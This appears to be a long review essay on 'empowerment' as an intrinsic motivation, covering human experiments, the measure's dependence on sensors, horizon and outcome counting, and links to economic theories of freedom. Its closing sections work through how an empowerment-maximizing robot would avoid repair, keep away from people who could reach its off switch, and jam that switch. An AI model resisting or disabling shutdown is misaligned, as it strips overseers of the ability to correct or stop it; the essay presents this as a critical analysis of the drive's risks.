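An engineer can build a robot to follow any of these drives, but it takes experiments to find out whether living things follow one. Salge and colleagues state three hypotheses about empowerment:

- The behavioral hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment.
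- The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation increases the empowerment of organisms, for example by giving them better senses.
- The AI hypothesis is that empowerment can give artificial agents a motivation that produces useful behavior without depending on a task.

The behavioral hypothesis is weak because it claims only that organisms act as if they maximize empowerment. Someone who hides a spare key outside the house acts as an empowerment maximizer would, but may only be following a habit. A stronger version would say that organisms actually compute their empowerment, and its defenders would have to explain how a brain does this. Salge and colleagues mention the stronger version because it can be true of artificial agents, but they do not propose it for living things.

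Experiments with people mostly bear on the weak behavioral hypothesis. To test the evolutionary hypothesis, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving simulated agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises. They also concede that the hypotheses may be too general to test as stated, so each experiment has to apply them to a particular situation. If the weak hypothesis holds for people, the situations they prefer should tend to have high empowerment. Testing this is difficult because control usually comes with other things people might want. A gadget with ten working buttons offers more novelty and more to learn than one with a single button, and its owner may have learned that such gadgets are useful.

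### Infants and simple choices

Infants have had little time to learn that control is useful. In the 1970s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to infants' feet, so that kicking moved the mobile. Infants as young as three months kicked to move it and varied their kicks. In similar experiments, infants turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on lights, and kept doing so even once they barely looked at the result. They smiled and cooed when their actions consistently had an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did.

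These findings are hard to explain if the moving mobile was itself the reward, or if the infants only wanted to see something new. Information gain is harder to exclude as an explanation. In a more recent version of the experiment, infants alternated between kicking and keeping still. Alternating reduces how much the mobile moves, but it is a good way to find out whether kicking makes a difference.

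Researchers can control rewards more precisely with adults. In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) measured divergence, which is how much a person's available actions differ in their outcome probabilities. Two buttons that each give a red or a blue token with equal probability have no divergence. If one button always gives red and the other always gives blue, divergence is at its maximum, although someone who presses both equally often still gets each color half the time. For two actions used equally often, a standard measure of divergence equals the mutual information between action and outcome.

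Participants preferred high divergence even when the expected value and the entropy of the outcomes were the same, so neither better payoffs nor more variety can explain this. *The Role of Outcome Divergence in Goal-Directed Choice* reported the same preference in an earlier experiment, where people chose between two pairs of actions. But actions with distinct outcomes let people get whichever outcome they currently want, and adults have had years to learn this. They may value control because it has usually been useful, even if it didn't increase their payoff in the experiment.

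### A game of combining elements

The largest test uses Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Some combinations produce a new element, which stays available for the rest of the game. Successful combinations follow everyday associations. For example, water and fire make steam. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29,493 unpaid players, who together tried almost 4.7 million combinations.

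Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to. In the game, "human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. This measure is closer to a count of future options than to a channel capacity. Players don't know what every combination will produce, so the researchers trained neural networks on parts of the game to approximate what people would expect. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one that the player could have tried.

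In this comparison, players tended to choose combinations with higher empowerment and higher uncertainty, where uncertainty reflects a preference for elements they had rarely used. The regression coefficients were 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players also kept playing longer after discovering elements with high empowerment, whereas recent successes on their own made them more likely to stop.

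A failed combination produces nothing to build on, so players who only wanted to succeed would also appear to seek empowerment. To separate these motives, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. The coefficient was then 0.08, and it was 0.12 in another analysis that controlled for the estimated chance of success. With millions of choices, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so their size is more informative. The analyses use different estimates of empowerment, but they suggest that much of the original effect was a preference for combinations likely to work. A smaller preference for empowerment remained, even after the researchers controlled for players' habit of reusing recent elements.

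Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. One had recognizable elements and 97 players, while the other had scrambled pictures, meaningless names and 98 players. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first and −0.05 in the second, where players had no way to guess which elements would be useful. People therefore seem to rely on what they know about the world when they look for new options.

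The design addresses novelty, success and recent use, but not every goal that would make empowering elements useful. Players in the two smaller versions received 10 cents per new element, which gave them a reason to want elements that led to others. The unpaid players may simply have wanted a large collection. Brändle and colleagues also mention, but did not test, that players may have set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, or tried to learn how the game worked. A new element never removes an old one, so the game can't show whether people would give anything up to keep their options open.

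### Losing control of a car

One can also test the hypothesis by reducing people's control and seeing how they react, rather than by asking what they choose. In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) had 12 people steer a car along a randomly moving road on a mobile phone. Players could move left, move right or do nothing. Each player tried three versions in random order, for two minutes each. Noise and delay reduced the channel capacity from the player's actions to the car's position.

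| Version | Disturbance | Empowerment | Players who liked it most | Players who liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | 1.58 bits | 9 | 1 |
| Medium | Noise | 0.49 bits | 3 | 4 |
| Low | Noise and a delay of 10 steps | 0.06 bits | 0 | 7 |

Average frustration rose as empowerment fell. The reported test statistic corresponds to an agreement of 0.57 between the players' rankings of the three versions, where 1 means that all 12 players ranked them in the same order. The agreement was 0.78 for the number of errors. But players did not perform significantly worse in the low-empowerment version than in the medium one, although they had only about an eighth as much empowerment.

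The players' wish to do well can also explain these results. They had to keep the car on the road and heard a beep whenever they failed, and the disturbances that reduced their empowerment also made the task harder. To separate this explanation from empowerment, one could give people precise controls and a road too fast to follow. If they were still frustrated, failure would be a better explanation than lack of control. A taste for novelty can't explain the results, because most people preferred the version with the fewest surprises.

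Research on balancing a pole has a similar limitation. In *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2023) found that people who balanced well kept the pole within a narrow range of states while varying their actions widely. Agents that maximize empowerment also tend to keep a pole upright, but these participants were told to balance it.

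### Control and variety in children

High empowerment requires both control and variety. An experiment with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults varied the two separately. Participants watched three machines on a screen, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. When someone put a star into a slot, the machine produced a star, which could be a different size. The fixed machine produced the same size from every slot. The random machine produced three sizes, but the slot did not affect which size came out. In the adjustable machine, larger slots produced larger stars.

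The fixed machine always gives the same result, whichever slot a person chooses. The person therefore has zero empowerment with it, as with the random machine, and $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits with the adjustable one.

Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and the participants had to make an extra-small star. The correct choice was the adjustable machine's new slot, which 81% of adults and 46% of children picked (chance was 33%). When they could keep one machine for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the adjustable one. Neither certainty nor variety alone explains these preferences, because the fixed machine was just as certain and the random machine just as varied. But the adjustable machine was also the most useful for the job, which may explain why participants preferred it.

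The behavioral hypothesis is about what organisms do without a specific goal, so choosing a machine for play tests it better than choosing one for work. For play, 59% of adults still chose the adjustable machine, but children split about evenly among the three machines, with 31% choosing the adjustable one. The same children favored the adjustable machine for work, so their still-developing ability to detect control can't fully explain the result. Both age groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work, perhaps out of curiosity.

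A follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults used two machines that made stars of varying size and brightness. On one machine, the choice of slot controlled size and brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot controlled brightness and size varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults picked the right slot out of eight. A preference for variety would not have helped them, since both machines produced equally varied stars. The experiment shows that people can recognize control, but because participants were told what result to produce, it does not show that people seek control.

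### Exploring without a score

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players can gather materials, build tools and fight monsters. They played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated objective. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements had higher empowerment and visited a greater variety of states. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements.

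The way Lidayan and colleagues calculated these quantities may explain part of the difference. They computed empowerment from the results each player had seen and summed it over all states. They treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, so an unexplored state contributed nothing. A player who made a new tool entered new states, which could only add to the total. They averaged information gain per step, however, and it fell as players ran out of new things to try. Players who explored a lot would therefore tend to have high empowerment on this measure, whatever their motive.

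The players' own goals are another possible explanation. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what people said to themselves as they played. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyze, those who mentioned goals, such as needing meat, more often also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people without an assigned goal may quickly set their own.

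*Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Dai and Gopnik, 2025) compared similar drives in tasks where people had to discover a rule. In the first experiment, 41 adults combined colored objects for up to ten minutes and then predicted the results of new combinations. A one-standard-deviation increase in empowerment raised the odds of choosing an action by 49%, compared with 12% for information gain and 10% for entropy, a measure of how broadly people explored. Only empowerment also predicted how well they did on the later test. But this experiment scored "information gain" by how rarely someone had tried an action, which makes it a measure of novelty.

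In the second experiment, Dai and Gopnik calculated information gain as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the rule. Forty adults built objects from three features, such as color and shape, to find out which features activated a detector. This time, the same increase in empowerment raised the odds of choosing an action by 56%, and the same increase in information gain raised them by 36%. People avoided actions with high entropy. Both empowerment and information gain predicted who identified the right features.

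Together the experiments are evidence that people do not explore indiscriminately, and the second suggests that information gain alone does not explain what they choose. However, the participants were told to find the rule and could earn bonuses for doing well. The link between empowerment and accuracy could also arise because people who have worked out a rule can control the results better.

### Curiosity against competence

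Empowerment alone may be a poor explanation of exploration. Salge and colleagues designed it to identify good states once an agent knows how its surroundings respond, not to guide exploration, and they regard it as a complement to curiosity.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares information gain and empowerment as drives for simulated agents, which have to learn what their actions do in a world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent driven by information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to predict its movements on the ice. An agent driven by one-step empowerment never left its starting position. Its model treated all results of an untried action as equally likely, so unfamiliar places seemed to offer no control. An agent driven by the sum of the two explored most of the world with fewer deaths per state discovered.

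If people sought only empowerment, and in this simple way, they would hardly explore. They must also have other drives, or some prior idea of where to find control. The players of Little Alchemy 2 had such an idea because they knew what fire and water are. The simulation can't determine how people combine the two drives, but it suggests that experiments should test combinations of drives as well as compare one drive against another.

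### From people's preferences to a machine's objective

Even conclusive evidence that people value control for its own sake would not show that machines should be built to do the same. According to Salge and colleagues, the preference evolved because it helps organisms survive and reproduce. A hospital robot can do its job well without reproducing, and sometimes its best action is to let someone switch it off, so the evolutionary argument does not justify giving it the same preference.

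People also have other drives that limit their desire for control. They take jobs, marry and have children because they care about particular outcomes, even though these choices close off some options. A designer who copies only the desire for control into a robot would have to decide separately what the robot should give up control for.

The participants in these experiments valued their own control. This suggests that nurses and patients would be frustrated if a robot took decisions away from them, but it doesn't justify giving the robot more control.

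## The assumptions that remain: sensors, actions, horizon and the counting of outcomes

An engineer who builds a robot to maximize its empowerment never has to rate one outcome above another. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues expect the formula to keep the same structure in most situations, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". But they also point out that anyone who applies it must make several choices that can affect the result. The engineer decides what the robot senses, which actions it considers, how far ahead it looks and how it predicts what will happen. The formula gives the same weight to every outcome the robot can tell apart.

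An agent uses empowerment to compare situations, so the choice of sensors, actions, horizon and method of counting outcomes matters mainly if it changes which situation has the most empowerment, rather than just making the values larger or smaller.

### What the sensors pick out

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues examined the effect of sensors using a grid world with a box in the middle. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it looked five steps ahead. In some versions it could push the box by walking into it, while in others the box was a fixed obstacle. Its sensor reported either its own position or both its own position and the box's.

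When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every cell had the same empowerment, as if there were no box. When the agent could also sense the box, empowerment was highest near the box. The agent's actions had the same effects in both versions, but an agent that senses the box counts two routes to the same cell as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. A box that the agent could not move lowered the empowerment of the cells around it by blocking the agent's path, and sensing that box made no difference because the agent could not affect it.

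A two-step version is small enough to count by hand. The table compares an agent standing beside the box with one too far to reach it.

| Box | What the agent senses | Outcomes beside the box | Empowerment beside the box | Empowerment far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushable | Its own position | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Pushable | Its own position and the box | 16 | 4.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
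| Fixed | Either | 11 | 3.46 bits | 3.70 bits |

The second row has three extra outcomes because the agent can end up in its starting cell, or in the cell on either side of the box, with or without having moved the box. The agent therefore has a reason to stay near the box if it can sense it, but otherwise has no reason to go anywhere.

A change of sensors can also reverse a preference. Suppose a robot can choose between two rooms. Room A has eight positions where it can stand and one light it can switch on or off. Room B has four positions and three lights. In both rooms, the robot can bring about every combination of position and lights within its horizon.

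| What the robot senses | Room A | Room B | Room it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | A |
| Position and lights | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 32 outcomes, 5 bits | B |

The rooms and the robot's possible actions are the same in both rows. Salge and Polani acknowledge that selecting sensors means deciding which differences between states of the world matter. An agent that senses only its position will take only mobility into account, while one with a camera may also consider the views it can reach. Salge and colleagues had earlier suggested using this effect on purpose. An engineer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate empowerment from a location sensor alone, which would indirectly give the agent a goal.

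Sensors determine which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, but not which outcome is better. Suppose a hospital robot has a sensor that detects whether a patient is asleep. While the patient sleeps, the robot can wake them or leave them alone, so it has two possible outcomes. Once the patient is awake, it has only one, because it can't put them back to sleep within its horizon. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore lets the patient sleep. Now suppose the robot has a pain sensor instead, and a supply of painkillers. While a patient has a headache, the robot has two possible outcomes, because it can give them a pill or not. Once the pill has worked, it has only one, because it can't bring the headache back, so it withholds the pill.

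An agent can also sense too much. If it could sense every action it had ever taken, every sequence of actions would lead to a different sensor state. Salge and colleagues point out that all situations would then have the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of sequences. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem with a robot that can write in a notebook. Marks on paper last and are easy to tell apart, so the robot may learn to fill the notebook with random symbols. With ten symbols, six marks have a million possible arrangements, which gives 19.9 bits of empowerment.

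### What the agent can do

The choice of actions has similar effects. If the engineer leaves the light switches out of the robot's list of actions, the robot will prefer Room A whether or not it senses the lights.

When actions vary in strength, the engineer also needs to limit them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent could otherwise raise its empowerment without end by making its actions larger. The fast Gaussian method limits the average power of the actions, whereas a real motor has a maximum force. Salge and colleagues say they chose the power limit because it makes the calculation tractable. A fixed minimum and maximum would describe a robot arm better, but they knew of no direct way to calculate the channel's capacity under those limits. The power limit can determine what the agent tries to achieve, since it affects whether the pendulum swings up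 or hangs still.

### How far ahead to look

Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of empowerment. With a horizon of one step, a robot in the middle of a tiny locked room has the same empowerment as a robot in an open field, because neither would touch a wall in that step.

Suppose a robot will be locked overnight in either a room of three by three cells or a corridor 21 cells long. The table gives its empowerment in the middle of each and at one end of the corridor.

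| Horizon | Middle of the room | Middle of the corridor | End of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3.17 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 steps | 3.17 bits | 4.39 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 20 steps | 3.17 bits | 4.39 bits | 4.39 bits |

If the robot looks two steps ahead, it prefers the room, where it can reach all nine cells, but it prefers the corridor if it looks ten steps ahead.

Ji and colleagues found a similar shift within a single grid world, where a wall with a narrow door divided the space in two. Their version of empowerment uses a discount factor, instead of a fixed number of steps, to set how far ahead the agent looks. When the agent looked about one step ahead on average, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half. When it looked about 19 steps ahead, empowerment was highest at the door, from which the agent could quickly reach either side. Looking further ahead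 would therefore draw a robot that maximizes empowerment toward doorways, even if an engineer wanted it to keep them clear.

In the last row of the corridor table, the horizon is 20 steps, so the robot can get from any cell to any other. All the cells therefore have the same empowerment, and the robot has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues give the example of a maze in which a horizon of 100 steps is enough to get from anywhere to anywhere else. They call the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that know everything and can do anything see no important differences between situations, so they have to act through beings with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did in the Trojan War. Empowerment can guide an agent only if the agent's senses or powers are limited, and Salge and colleagues left open how to choose the right limits.

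With a very long horizon, the differences that remain between states are mainly the ones the agent can't undo. An agent in the locked room never has as many options as one in the corridor, and an agent in lava never regains its options. These differences may help an agent avoid disasters, but they won't help it decide what to do on an ordinary day.

A short horizon has the opposite weakness, because the agent ignores anything that happens later. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which restrict people's actions now to prevent damage later. An agent with a short horizon would consider the restriction but not the damage. In practice, the amount of computation required often limits how far ahead an agent looks.

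### Noise, other agents and what the agent has yet to learn

Empowerment is lower where outcomes are unpredictable, because noise leaves more uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known.

Take the workshop where a robot's four buttons each turn on a different lamp, which gives it 2 bits. Suppose that one time in five, a visitor presses a button at random just after the robot does. The robot then gets the lamp it chose 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Its empowerment is

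$$2 - H(0.85,\,0.05,\,0.05,\,0.05) = 2 - 0.85 = 1.15 \text{ bits}$$

An empty workshop with only three lamps would give the robot 1.58 bits of empowerment. The robot would therefore give up a lamp to get away from the visitor, even though the visitor usually does nothing.

How strongly an agent avoids others depends on what its forward model assumes about them. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character maximized its own empowerment. The human player could shoot arrows, and the companion's model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely. The companion therefore expected to be shot some of the time and stayed out of the player's line of fire. The researchers then changed only this model, adding a "trust assumption" that the player would not do anything to kill the companion, and the companion became less inclined to flee.

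A perfectly predictable partner, by contrast, can be very attractive to an agent that seeks empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes two agents that take turns sending messages. If one has a fixed, distinct answer to each message, the other can choose messages at random and still control every answer. Both agents can reach maximum empowerment this way without communicating anything useful. A drive for empowerment thus favors partners that the agent can control, though many people would not consider them the best partners.

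An agent's ignorance lowers its estimate of its empowerment just as noise does. Suppose there is no visitor, but the robot is new to the workshop and its model gives each button an 85% chance of lighting the right lamp. Its estimate is again 1.15 bits. Salge and Polani stress that the formula gives the same result in both cases, even though more practice would remove only the ignorance. They expect an empowerment-driven agent to be wary at first of complicated new situations and of other agents, and suggest that it may need something like the socialization of young animals. In the simulation by Mantiuk and colleagues, an agent driven by one-step empowerment had an extreme form of this problem and never left its starting position.

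An engineer can reduce the problem by training the robot's model before turning on the drive. But someone then has to decide what the robot should practice, and the robot will tend to favor the places and people it learned about during training.

### Every outcome has the same weight

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about and how easily it can tell them apart, regardless of how good or bad they are. This assumption would remain even with ideal sensors, a well-chosen horizon and a perfect model.

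*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent could become obsessed with a switch that has many settings. A switch with 64 settings gives the agent 6 bits of empowerment, more than either of the two rooms with lights. According to the paper, changing the agent probably can't solve this, because other drives based on information have similar problems. The paper proposes changing the environment instead, for example by making every action use energy. When its energy runs low, the agent loses control of its movements, so it has to leave the switch to recharge. But it can still go back to the switch, and the designer now has to decide what should be scarce.

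When an agent has fine control, the number of outcomes it can reach can have almost nothing to do with how much those outcomes matter. Suppose one robot can place a cup at any of a million distinguishable points within a square millimeter, and another can take the cup to any of 1,000 rooms. The first has 19.9 bits of empowerment and the second has 10, but a thirsty person would care only about what the second can do. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, an agent's empowerment can grow without limit while its ability to obtain a reward that varies smoothly from place to place becomes arbitrarily small.

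### The same problem in economics

Economists met the question of how to count options long before there were robots that maximize empowerment. If freedom of choice has value in itself, one needs a way to tell which of two sets of options offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for such a ranking:

- **No choice:** Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, calls this condition "Indifference Between No-choice Situations".
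- **More is better:** Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. For example, a choice of tea or coffee offers the same freedom as a choice of juice or milk, regardless of which drinks people prefer. Tea alone and juice alone offer equal freedom, so by independence, adding coffee to each makes tea and coffee equal to juice and coffee. Coffee alone and milk alone also offer equal freedom, so adding juice to each makes juice and coffee equal to juice and milk. The same reasoning works for larger sets, and the second condition ranks a set of three above a set of two. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting principle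 naive.

The theorem was about people's freedom, so applying it to empowerment is an inference, though a short one. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so it ranks situations in the same order as that number does. Ranking situations by empowerment in such a world is therefore equivalent to accepting all three of the theorem's conditions, and anyone who dislikes the ranking has to give up at least one of them.

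The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the quality of the options matters. It would be odd to say that a person has as much freedom with three options they consider terrible as with three they consider excellent. His objection applies even to the condition about having no choice, which treats being forced to do something dreadful the same as being forced to do something pleasant. Empowerment does this too, since a situation with only one possible outcome has 0 bits whether the outcome is comfort or agony. The condition that more options are better has a similar problem. Because of it, the robot at the edge of a cliff has higher empowerment without a railing, although the extra option is to fall.

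Independence gives implausible results when options are alike. Suppose one traveler can only take a train and another can only take a blue car. By the first condition they are equally free. If both are now offered a red car as well, independence implies that they are still equally free, although the first can choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colors of car. Empowerment can do better than simple counting, because an agent that can't see color treats the two cars as one outcome, and in a noisy world, outcomes that are hard to tell apart add less to empowerment. But outcomes that are hard to tell apart may not be equally useful, as when two pills look and taste the same but one is poison.

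#### Options for an uncertain future

The economist David Kreps (1979) gave a different reason to want more options, which is that people don't know what they will want later. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. The person never objects to a larger menu, and an addition that is useless on one menu is also useless on any larger one. Kreps proved that such a person behaves as if they valued each menu $M$ by

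$$V(M) = \sum_t p(t)\max_{x \in M} u(x,t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of having taste $t$ later, and $u(x,t)$ is how much the person would then like item $x$. The person expects to choose the best item on the menu once they know their taste.

For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance they will want fish for lunch tomorrow, a 40% chance they will want noodles and a 10% chance they will want soup. Getting what they want is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A café that serves fish and noodles has an expected value of 0.9, while one that serves five kinds of soup has an expected value of 0.1. Someone who counted options would choose the soup café, because five options give 2.32 bits and two give 1 bit.

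In *Maximizing freedom of decision*, Suppes examines a simpler rule that values a set only by the expected utility of its best option, and notes that it is close to Kreps's theory. The rule violates independence, because under it both cafés become equally good if each adds a dish that the person is sure to prefer to everything else. Suppes observes that someone who follows this rule has given up the concept of freedom and kept only utility.

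Foster (2011), in *Freedom, Opportunity, and Well-Being*, arranges the main ways of measuring freedom by how much they assume about preferences. With no preferences, one counts the options; with a single preference, one looks at the best option; and with several possible preferences, one uses what Foster calls effective freedom. Empowerment belongs with the counting measures in this scheme.

Yet the usual argument for empowerment is closer to Kreps's. Salge and colleagues value options because options prepare an agent for whatever may happen. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, distinguishes this instrumental value of freedom from its intrinsic value, and places Pattanaik and Xu's result on the intrinsic side. Empowerment is thus justified on instrumental grounds, but its formula suits the intrinsic view.

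Kreps's formula and counting produce the same ranking if each of $N$ possible outcomes is equally likely to be the only one the agent will want, and all are worth the same if wanted. The formula then gives a set of $k$ outcomes the value $k/N$. Counting is therefore reasonable for an agent that has no idea what it will want. But assigning equal probabilities requires a list of outcomes, and the agent's sensors determine that list. If the person treats soup as one dish, it is one of three, along with fish and noodles, and they have a 33% chance of wanting it. If they can distinguish five soup recipes, there are seven dishes, and the chance that they will want some kind of soup rises to 71%.

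#### When empowerment does prepare an agent

Ji and colleagues prove a result that depends on the same kind of assumption. They consider an agent that has learned a set of skills and is then told how much reward it will get in each state. The rewards are random and independent of each other, with an average of zero and the same spread everywhere. The agent picks the skill that will earn the most. Its average reward from doing so, $J$, is at least

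$$J \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where $Z$ is the skill, $S_+$ is the later state and the mutual information is in nats. The best set of skills makes the mutual information equal to empowerment, so high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a task that nobody has specified yet. This is the best theoretical support so far for the AI hypothesis of Salge and colleagues, although Ji and colleagues call it only a partial answer.

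The guarantee is only a minimum, so a situation with more empowerment isn't always better. Suppose a robot can reliably go to either of two rooms, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another building it can aim for any of three rooms, but it ends up in each of the other two 10% of the time, which gives it 0.66 bits. If the reward in each room comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a robot that learns the rewards before choosing will earn 0.56 on average in the first building and 0.59 in the second. The third room more than makes up for the lower reliability, but a robot that maximized empowerment would choose the first building.

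The guarantee also fails if some states are more likely to matter than others, as is the case in most real tasks. A hospital, for example, is much more likely to need a robot to deliver medicine than to arrange trolleys in a particular pattern. Ji and colleagues show that in such cases an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt, because it may control only things that don't affect the reward.

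### Are the choices few, general and fixed by the body?

Defenders of empowerment can accept all this and still argue that it assumes much less than a reward function does. Salge and Polani argue that the formula stays practically the same for different robots and has very few parameters. In a discrete world, they count the horizon as the only explicit parameter. They count the selection of sensors and actions, which evolution has already made for most animals, as a less obvious one.

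An engineer can specify empowerment with a list of sensors and actions, a horizon and a model, while a reward function for a hospital may need a term for every kind of outcome that matters. But even these few choices can have large effects. Adding one sensor reversed the ranking of the two rooms.

The claim that they are general is also partly right. Salge and colleagues list a pendulum that swings up, an agent that finds the center of a maze and sensors that evolve to suit their surroundings, all produced by the same principle. A designer writing rewards by hand would have needed a new one for each. But Salge and colleagues add that the results are often what a human observer would assume to be the goal, and that empowerment is a poor choice when the goal is different. The pendulum also needed the right motor strength. The evidence for generality would be stronger if researchers fixed the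 horizon, the noise and the limits on action in advance and used them unchanged in many different worlds. Salge and Polani seem to have become more cautious on this point. In 2014, Salge and colleagues required a good drive to work in many kinds of body "without external tuning", while the 2017 version allows a little tuning.

The appeal to the body works best for animals. The senses of a fish in a dark cave reflect what helped its ancestors survive, which is already a selection of what matters, even though neither the fish nor anyone else chose them. Salge and colleagues also explain that a drive that evolved because it helps on average can still regularly cause harm in some circumstances, or outlast the conditions in which it was useful.

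The argument is weaker for a robot, because an engineer designs its body. Robots often have more sensors than they need, and Salge and Polani suggest using mainly those associated with "capabilities worth preserving". To follow this advice, the engineer has to judge which capabilities those are. The body also doesn't determine the horizon. The equal weight of outcomes is part of the formula, so the engineer never has to choose it and may never notice it.

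These assumptions differ in kind from those in a reward function. A designer who writes a reward has to say that sleep is better than noise and by how much, while one who uses empowerment only has to decide whether the robot should detect the difference. That decision is easier and requires no numbers, but it takes the same foresight. Someone who forgot to include sleeping patients in the reward function would probably also forget to give the robot a sensor for them.

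## Agents that maximise their own empowerment: self-preservation and power-seeking

An agent that maximises empowerment avoids breaking down for the same reason that it avoids dead ends. A robot that has stopped working has zero empowerment, like the robot that fell off the cliff, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. A hospital robot therefore needs nothing extra to account for its own breakdown, although it needs a special sensor to account for a sleeping patient.

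A reward function usually needs a separate term for self-preservation. A designer who doesn't want a robot to fall down the stairs, for example, has to choose a penalty for falling. With empowerment, the designer doesn't have to set one, because a fall already lowers the robot's empowerment by taking away what it could otherwise have done. Salge and Polani add that an agent can use a drop in empowerment as a warning before it reaches a state it can't recover from. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent whose existence is precarious can also use empowerment to judge which features of the world matter to it, without a designer having to list them.

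However, the measure doesn't distinguish death from other ways of losing control. A robot that looks only ten seconds ahead has zero empowerment while it is switched off for a five-minute repair, so it would avoid the repair as strongly as it would avoid being scrapped. It would also ignore rust that won't affect its movements for a year. The drive protects the agent's control over its near future, which usually requires the agent to survive.

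### Keeping clear of walls and people

Salge and Polani describe a 2013 experiment in which Leu and colleagues used this drive in a physical robot that had to follow a person around a room with obstacles. The engineers explicitly programmed the robot to follow the person. The robot learned how its surroundings responded to its movements and calculated its empowerment at each point on a map of the room. It then scaled these values by the distance to the person, so that it would move closer while keeping its options open. The robot stayed away from walls and obstacles. It also avoided a narrow passage between it and the person, because the passage would have restricted its movement. Avoiding tight spaces is often sensible, but here it hindered the robot from following the person.

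The robot's model left out what the person might do. Salge and Polani included the person's possible movements in a simplified simulation, where a safety mechanism turned the robot off whenever it was within a fixed distance of a person. They calculated the robot's empowerment at each position, using 2,000 random paths for the person over the next three steps. Empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance and low just outside it, since the person could step closer and trigger the shutdown. A robot that moved to increase its empowerment would therefore stay away from the person.

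They then gave the robot a more accurate model, which predicted that the person would walk toward the upper left. The zone of low empowerment shifted in that direction, and its edge became sharper. On the side the person was leaving, the robot could come closer without losing as much empowerment. The room and safety mechanism were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the robot's predictions.

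The safety mechanism was meant to protect the person from the robot, but in the robot's calculation it was a hazard that moved with the person. A robot that avoids people is unlikely to collide with them, but it also avoids anyone who needs to reach its switch. Salge and Polani note that empowerment has no built-in bias for or against human company. A robot would approach someone who repairs it if its model covers a long enough period to include the benefit. Otherwise it would probably drift away over time.

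### Why an off switch lowers empowerment

A small calculation shows the robot's reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose the grid robot is on open ground and looks two steps ahead, so it can reach 13 cells and has 3.70 bits of empowerment. A nurse standing nearby may press its off switch before it moves, with probability $p$. Once off, the robot gets one fixed reading, which carries no information about the action it chose. If it could otherwise reach $N$ outcomes, its empowerment is

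$$\mathfrak{E} = (1-p)\log_2 N$$

The table compares three situations for a nurse who presses the switch one time in five.

| Situation | Cells within two steps | Chance of shutdown | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, within the nurse's reach | 13 | 20% | 2.96 bits |
| Beside a wall, out of reach | 9 | 0% | 3.17 bits |
| Open ground, with the switch jammed | 13 | 0% | 3.70 bits |

The robot prefers the wall to the open ground whenever the chance of shutdown is more than about one in seven. Jamming the switch is better still, so a robot that follows the greedy rule will do so if it takes only one move. The calculation doesn't include the nurse's reasons for using the switch, so the result is the same even if the robot is about to roll over someone's foot.

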